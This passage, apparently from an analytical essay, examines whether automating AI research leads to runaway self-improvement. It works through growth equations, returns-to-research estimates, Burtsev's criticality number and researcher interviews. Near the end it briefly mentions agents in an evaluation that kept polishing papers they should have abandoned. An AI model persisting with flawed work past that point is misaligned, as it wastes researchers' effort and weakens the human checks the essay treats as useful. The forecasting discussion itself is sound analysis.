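| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

METR's lowest figure and the staff's estimate imply contributions from AI that differ by a factor of 75, but the resulting dates for the Automated Coder are only about two and a half years apart. So if growth is exponential, uncertainty about today's uplift affects the forecast less than one might expect. The forecast depends mostly on that assumption, and a few surveys at one company are weak evidence for it.

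The project's full model gives similar dates, but in it the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, so uplift minus 1 doesn't double at a constant rate. Automating a task speeds up coding more when few tasks are left. If AI does its part instantly, going from 50% to 55% of the work speeds up coding by 11%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles its speed. The forecasters also set the curve's upper limit above 100%, so that AI eventually masters every coding task. With a limit of exactly 100%, people would remain better at some important task forever, which they consider unrealistic.

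The full model also allows the growth of effective compute to change. Growth can speed up as AI improves algorithms, or slow down if companies add chips or staff less quickly. The model calculates the uplift of an Automated Coder instead of taking a guess as an input. The median result is 32x, which would take about five doublings from 2x, or 25 months at a constant five months each. Faster growth near the end shortens this. The forecasters suspect that 32x is somewhat too high, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

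Until recently, the forecasting model also left out the time it takes to train a new AI model before an improved algorithm is useful. Including this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Training time limits how quickly small steps can follow one another, and there may be other practical limits that nobody has thought of yet. To allow for them, one of the forecasters set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

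He also thinks the trend in uplift could slow if models' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill. Weaknesses in honesty and judgement have presumably limited uplift already, so the trend partly accounts for them. But if the work needs all three, programmers may get code almost instantly and still have to spend most of the day checking whether to trust it.

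## Whether replacing the researchers starts runaway improvement

Suppose AI tools become good enough that a company dismisses its last researcher and its AI continues the research alone. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because a better AI would also be better at improving AI. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Brian Tomasik expresses this idea in two equations and explains why he doubts it.

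Let *I* be the intelligence of AI at time *t*. While people design AI, it improves at a constant rate that depends on how good the engineers are:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*

Once AI designs itself, it improves in proportion to the intelligence it already has:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

The first equation gives a straight line and the second an exponential curve. The exponential always overtakes the line eventually, but it can take a long time. Suppose people add 10 points a year, while a self-designing AI adds 5% of its own score. At 100 points, the AI adds only 5 points a year, and it doesn't match the people's rate until it reaches 200. If a company handed over the work at 100 points, its AI would need about 14 years to reach 200, and 25 years to catch up with the score the researchers would have reached by then.

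The company could also have people and AI work on the design together. If their contributions add up, the AI gains 15 points a year at the start, and its intelligence already feeds back into its improvement. So the feedback in the second equation doesn't depend on replacing the people.

Growth runs away only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. Exponential growth doesn't meet that condition. At 5% a year, the AI takes 14 years to go from 100 to 200 and another 14 to go from 200 to 400. Tomasik points out that the world economy also uses its own output to grow, and it grows exponentially without exploding. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for doublings that speed up without more people, more chips or any other growing input from outside. They distinguish this from the point at which AI can do the research as well as people at the same cost.

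### Improving a mind as able as your own

Tomasik isn't convinced by the second equation. Writing in 2014, he argues that people already understand the code of the AI they build and are much smarter than it is. Something far less intelligent than you is usually easier to improve than something as intelligent as you, so if anything, AI should be improving fastest while people are still ahead of it. Once it passes them, it has to improve itself without a smarter mind to copy. He compares this to business, where a company that is catching up can take apart the market leader's product, but the leader has nobody to learn from.

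This would change the second equation. If each further point gets harder to gain in proportion to *I*, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra ability, and the AI improves at a constant rate again.

Tomasik's argument is partly right about language models, which learned a great deal by imitating human writing and have no superhuman writing to imitate next. But developers mostly improve a model by changing how they train it and measuring the result. This requires a way to tell which version is better, as AlphaGo Zero had, but not a smarter mind to copy. The bootstrapping problem is probably worst for skills like research taste, which are hard to score, and mildest for things like computational efficiency. An AI that finds a way to run itself with half the computation has made a clear improvement without becoming any smarter.

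Tomasik himself says the best reply to the bootstrapping argument is that AI can think fast and copy itself. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and a company could run more copies as it added hardware. He also cites Hanson's objection that faster minds would raise output once without making it grow faster from then on. In the first equation, multiplying *c* by 10,000 makes the line much steeper but doesn't make it curve upward. Tomasik adds that even a single jump could drastically change the balance of power between people and machines.

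Running many copies of an AI may also help less than expected. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an essay from October 2026, Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. He finds that more agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that few such experiments exist. Speed may be enough for runaway improvement if AI improves mainly through thousands of small changes, but the limit on harder problems is a bigger obstacle if progress depends on a few difficult breakthroughs.

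Hanson's single jump becomes a series of jumps if the AI uses its extra labour to reduce the computing power each copy needs. The same chips can then run more copies, which look for further reductions. How long this continues depends on how quickly those reductions get harder to find.

### Returns to research effort

Economists describe this with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software is twice as efficient if the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI.

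Suppose AI does all the research and extra workers add in full, so that twice as many copies do twice as much research. For efficiency to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of workers, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

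If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last but has twice as many workers, so every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, so with twice the workers it takes about 11% less time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and about 35% more time.

These differences compound. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.2, all later doublings together take about eight more years, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite after about nine. If *r* is 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years. People do none of the research in either case, so removing them can't explain the difference.

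When the equation predicts infinite efficiency, it has stopped describing anything real. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a growth curve can become vertical only if the time from one AI to its successor shrinks towards zero. If each successor takes at least a month, growth stays finite, though it can still be faster than any exponential if the gain from each AI to the next keeps rising.

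### How Forethought estimated the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that *r* could be above 1. They imagined AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, and assumed a fixed supply of chips. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computation needed to run a good image recognition program fell by a factor of 18. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which is what *r* above 1 means.

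In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden published an estimate for the research organisation Forethought, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They had no data on AI that does its own research, so they based the estimate on what human researchers had achieved and then adjusted it.

| Step in the estimate | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Record of training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
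| Doubled, because efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Raised for improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Lowered because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lowered because researchers no longer get bigger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Lowered because returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

They divided and multiplied the median by three to get the range, and they estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

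Several adjustments are bigger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. In the second step, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 because small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. With 1.7 and no other change, the final estimate is 1.02. Without the second step, it is 0.6. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 1.

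The 11% and 35% figures are also based on the assumption that the pace of research rises in proportion to the number of workers. Davidson and Houlden think that doubling the AI workforce would raise the pace by only about 23%, because copies duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of compute. Their *r* already accounts for this smaller gain, so it doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, but it makes the change more gradual. The exponent in the formula becomes 0.3 × (1/*r* − 1).

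Their model also starts with a big jump. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, which gives the company 900 times as much labour. Their median guess is that software then improves eight times faster, so a doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. The last column of the next table combines this jump with their more gradual formula and keeps *r* constant. That is simpler than their own model, in which *r* falls as software approaches its limits.

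| *r* | Each doubling, if workers add in full | Each doubling, on Davidson and Houlden's assumption | Time for software to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% slower | 37% slower | 22 months |
| 0.7 | 35% slower | 9% slower | 6 months |
| 1 | Same | Same | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% quicker | 3% quicker | 3 months |
| 3.6 | 39% quicker | 14% quicker | 2 months |

At the earlier pace, the same improvement would take two and a half years. In the top row, the loop slows sharply and the last doubling takes six months, but the company still reaches that improvement sooner than it would have with human researchers. So in the first year or two, the size of the initial jump can matter more than whether the loop sustains itself.

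That jump comes from having 900 times as much labour. An AI that replaced the staff but did only the same amount of equally good work would produce no jump. The gain would also be smaller if AI had already helped people find the easy improvements, which seems likely if one weak skill delays full replacement. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model with a gradual build-up and got similar results. They think it about 60% likely that the loop would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit ten.

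They assume that people are no longer involved at all, so nobody pauses the work to understand a new development, check that it is safe or get legal advice. A company that did pause would complete each round of improvement more slowly, even with the same AI.

### Feedback with people in the loop

AI can, in principle, feed back into its own improvement before it replaces the researchers. In a July note on the economics of AI progress, METR (2026) avoided the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" and asked how strong the feedback is.

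In September 2026, a paper proposed a way to express that strength as a single number. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea from epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His number is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and release, and *σ* is how much harder the next improvement gets. Suppose a better model could make research 3% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost, and the next improvement gets 1% harder to find. *R* is then 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5, and the gain leads to a bigger one. If the next improvement gets 2% harder instead, *R* is 0.75 and the gains die away.

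Burtsev's boundary is at *R* = 1, which doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. In his model, people can still be involved in the work on either side of it. A company that checks AI's ideas quickly and uses the good ones may have a high *χ* even with plenty of staff, while a fully automated laboratory has a low *χ* if most of its output fails in use. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that losses of this kind will keep the loop from running away, because more agents and compute will also bring more waste and repetition.

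AI can improve rapidly even if *R* is not above 1. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money or staff speeds up the feedback and the growth in difficulty equally, so AI improves faster but *R* stays the same. Progress also looks ordinary at first when *R* has only just passed 1. The time between one AI and the next also limits how fast the loop can run. If *R* is 2 and an improvement takes six months to benefit later research, an advantage can double every six months at most, however much research the company does in between.

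To show how much depends on feedback, Burtsev simulated several futures that all start from the same AI and differ only in *a*.

| Value of *a* | *R* at the start | Years until general AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The differences between the rows are more interesting than the dates, which are of little use because he invented most of the inputs and set the basic pace to match surveys in which experts expected general AI around 2050. With *a* at 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. With *a* at 3, *R* rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back well before general AI arrives, and that is enough to shorten the second stage from 72 years to 12.

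Burtsev is right that ability alone doesn't determine when a loop becomes self-amplifying, but ability still matters. In his simulations, *χ* rises as AI becomes more capable, presumably because better AI produces more work that people can use.

The boundary can also be drawn around a whole industry. Suppose three companies each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.25 from each competitor's advances. None could sustain the loop alone, but *R* for the three together is 1.1. One company could then dismiss all its researchers and still depend on feedback that passes through people elsewhere.

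### The four combinations

Replacing the researchers and self-sustaining acceleration are therefore separate thresholds, and a company could cross either one first.

| | Progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips | Progress accelerates with the same staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| People still do some of the research | AI helps, but growth depends on hiring and on buying compute | People and AI improve AI faster and faster, for as long as people can keep up |
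| AI does all the research | Research continues without people, and each advance takes longer than the last | Runaway improvement as Good imagined it |

The bottom-left case, in which AI fully replaces the researchers but doesn't start runaway improvement, is easy to overlook. An AI that met Cotra's test of adequacy, making at least some progress alone, might be in this position from the start. A brilliant AI might also be in it once it had found most of the good ideas.

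The top-right case probably can't last forever, because by Amdahl's law the work left to people eventually limits the total speedup. To go further, AI has to take over more of that work or make people faster at it. But a company could change a great deal before it reached the limit, even without replacing its researchers.

A company could lose self-sustaining acceleration by removing researchers too early. Suppose *a*/*σ* is 1.5 and, with researchers checking the work, 80% of the potential benefit reaches the next model, so *R* is 1.2. If the company dismisses the researchers and the AI accepts more of its own bad ideas, the share might fall to 50%. *R* would then be 0.75, and the loop would begin to fade even though the research was fully autonomous.

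### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues try to work out which column AI companies are in today. They hold human labour fixed and ask whether better AI is enough to accelerate progress. People can stay involved indefinitely, though they may become a bottleneck if AI lacks something like research taste.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

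returns to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × extra ability per unit of efficiency > 1

They estimated the first by noting that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, which gives returns of about 1. For the third, they used Epoch AI's index of general capability. Tripling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points have to roughly triple research effort, which means each point has to increase it by about 15%.

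There is very little direct evidence on the second quantity, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x productivity uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Even this is probably too high, since it comes from a staff survey and people's labour is only one part of research effort.

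By the same method, the answer depends heavily on the true uplift. METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers gave estimates between 1.4x and 2x.

| True uplift over the 16 points | Extra research effort per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.1% | 13.5 times |
| 1.4x | 2.1% | 7.3 times |
| 2x | 4.4% | 3.6 times |
| 4x | 9% | 1.8 times |

These are averages, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If the company's models gained eight points in that time, each point raised the uplift by roughly the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

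Their condition covers only improvements in software. They also describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which the company spends on chips and data. That loop can speed up progress without replacing anyone. However, AI might keep getting better at tasks with a clear score, such as making an algorithm faster, without improving much at the rest of what people want from it.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

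Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. In a September 2026 essay, he calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, his figure implies that today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. By Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this would be right if the true uplift were about 1.3x to 1.6x, which is believable.

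Naam expects AI to improve itself without people eventually. But he thinks each improvement will still be harder to find than the last, so even fully autonomous research won't lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. Of the four combinations, he expects AI companies to end up in the bottom left.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time were about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI 2027 had forecast about 11 hours for July. The actual length was 16 times shorter than the first figure and 44 times shorter than the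 second, though he accepts that the tasks aren't the same. He also points to Anthropic's data, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

This evidence is fairly convincing on whether AI can replace researchers, but much weaker on the strength of the self-improvement loop. An agent that needs a correction every 15 minutes can't run a laboratory, but it might still double the output of the person correcting it, and that output goes into the next model.

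The November 2026 essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's other arguments. One is that, because of diminishing returns, further progress requires exponentially more compute and money. Another is that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the first argument. They find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

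Naam's claim about acceleration now looks doubtful. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders still can't check much of the evidence for this.

Even if METR is right, a single doubling of the pace isn't self-sustaining acceleration, and Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. The pace might settle at the new level, as Hanson would predict, or keep rising. Finding out which would require seeing what happens when the company's other inputs stop growing, and no leading company is likely to try that voluntarily.

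Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason to doubt Naam's figure. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because both reward persistently trying many fairly easy ideas. If so, a factor of 5 to 10 might not last long. The comparison gives less reason to expect a sudden improvement in choosing what to study, because those choices are much harder to check.

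### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers often treat the two thresholds as one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen of the researchers described much the same path. AI first speeds up coding while people supervise it, then handles parts of the research by itself while people set the direction, and finally carries out whole research projects. The researchers largely agreed up to that point but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

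Even so, all but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. The wording of the interviews may have encouraged this. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for the participants as exponential growth that, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. This definition treats both thresholds as the same point and leaves out research that continues without people but slows down.

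The sample has problems too. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most. They found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through recommendations. The interviews are a good record of how informed people reason about automation but can't show how common each view is in the field. They also took place before most of the coding gains of 2026.

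One professor predicted that in the final stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people. It seems plausible that companies would try this, but whether it would speed up their research depends on what the remaining people are doing. If they mostly approve experiments that the AI was right to propose, they only add delay. However, the agents in the shadow evaluation kept polishing papers that should have been abandoned. If a company's AI still did that, removing people would also remove a useful check.
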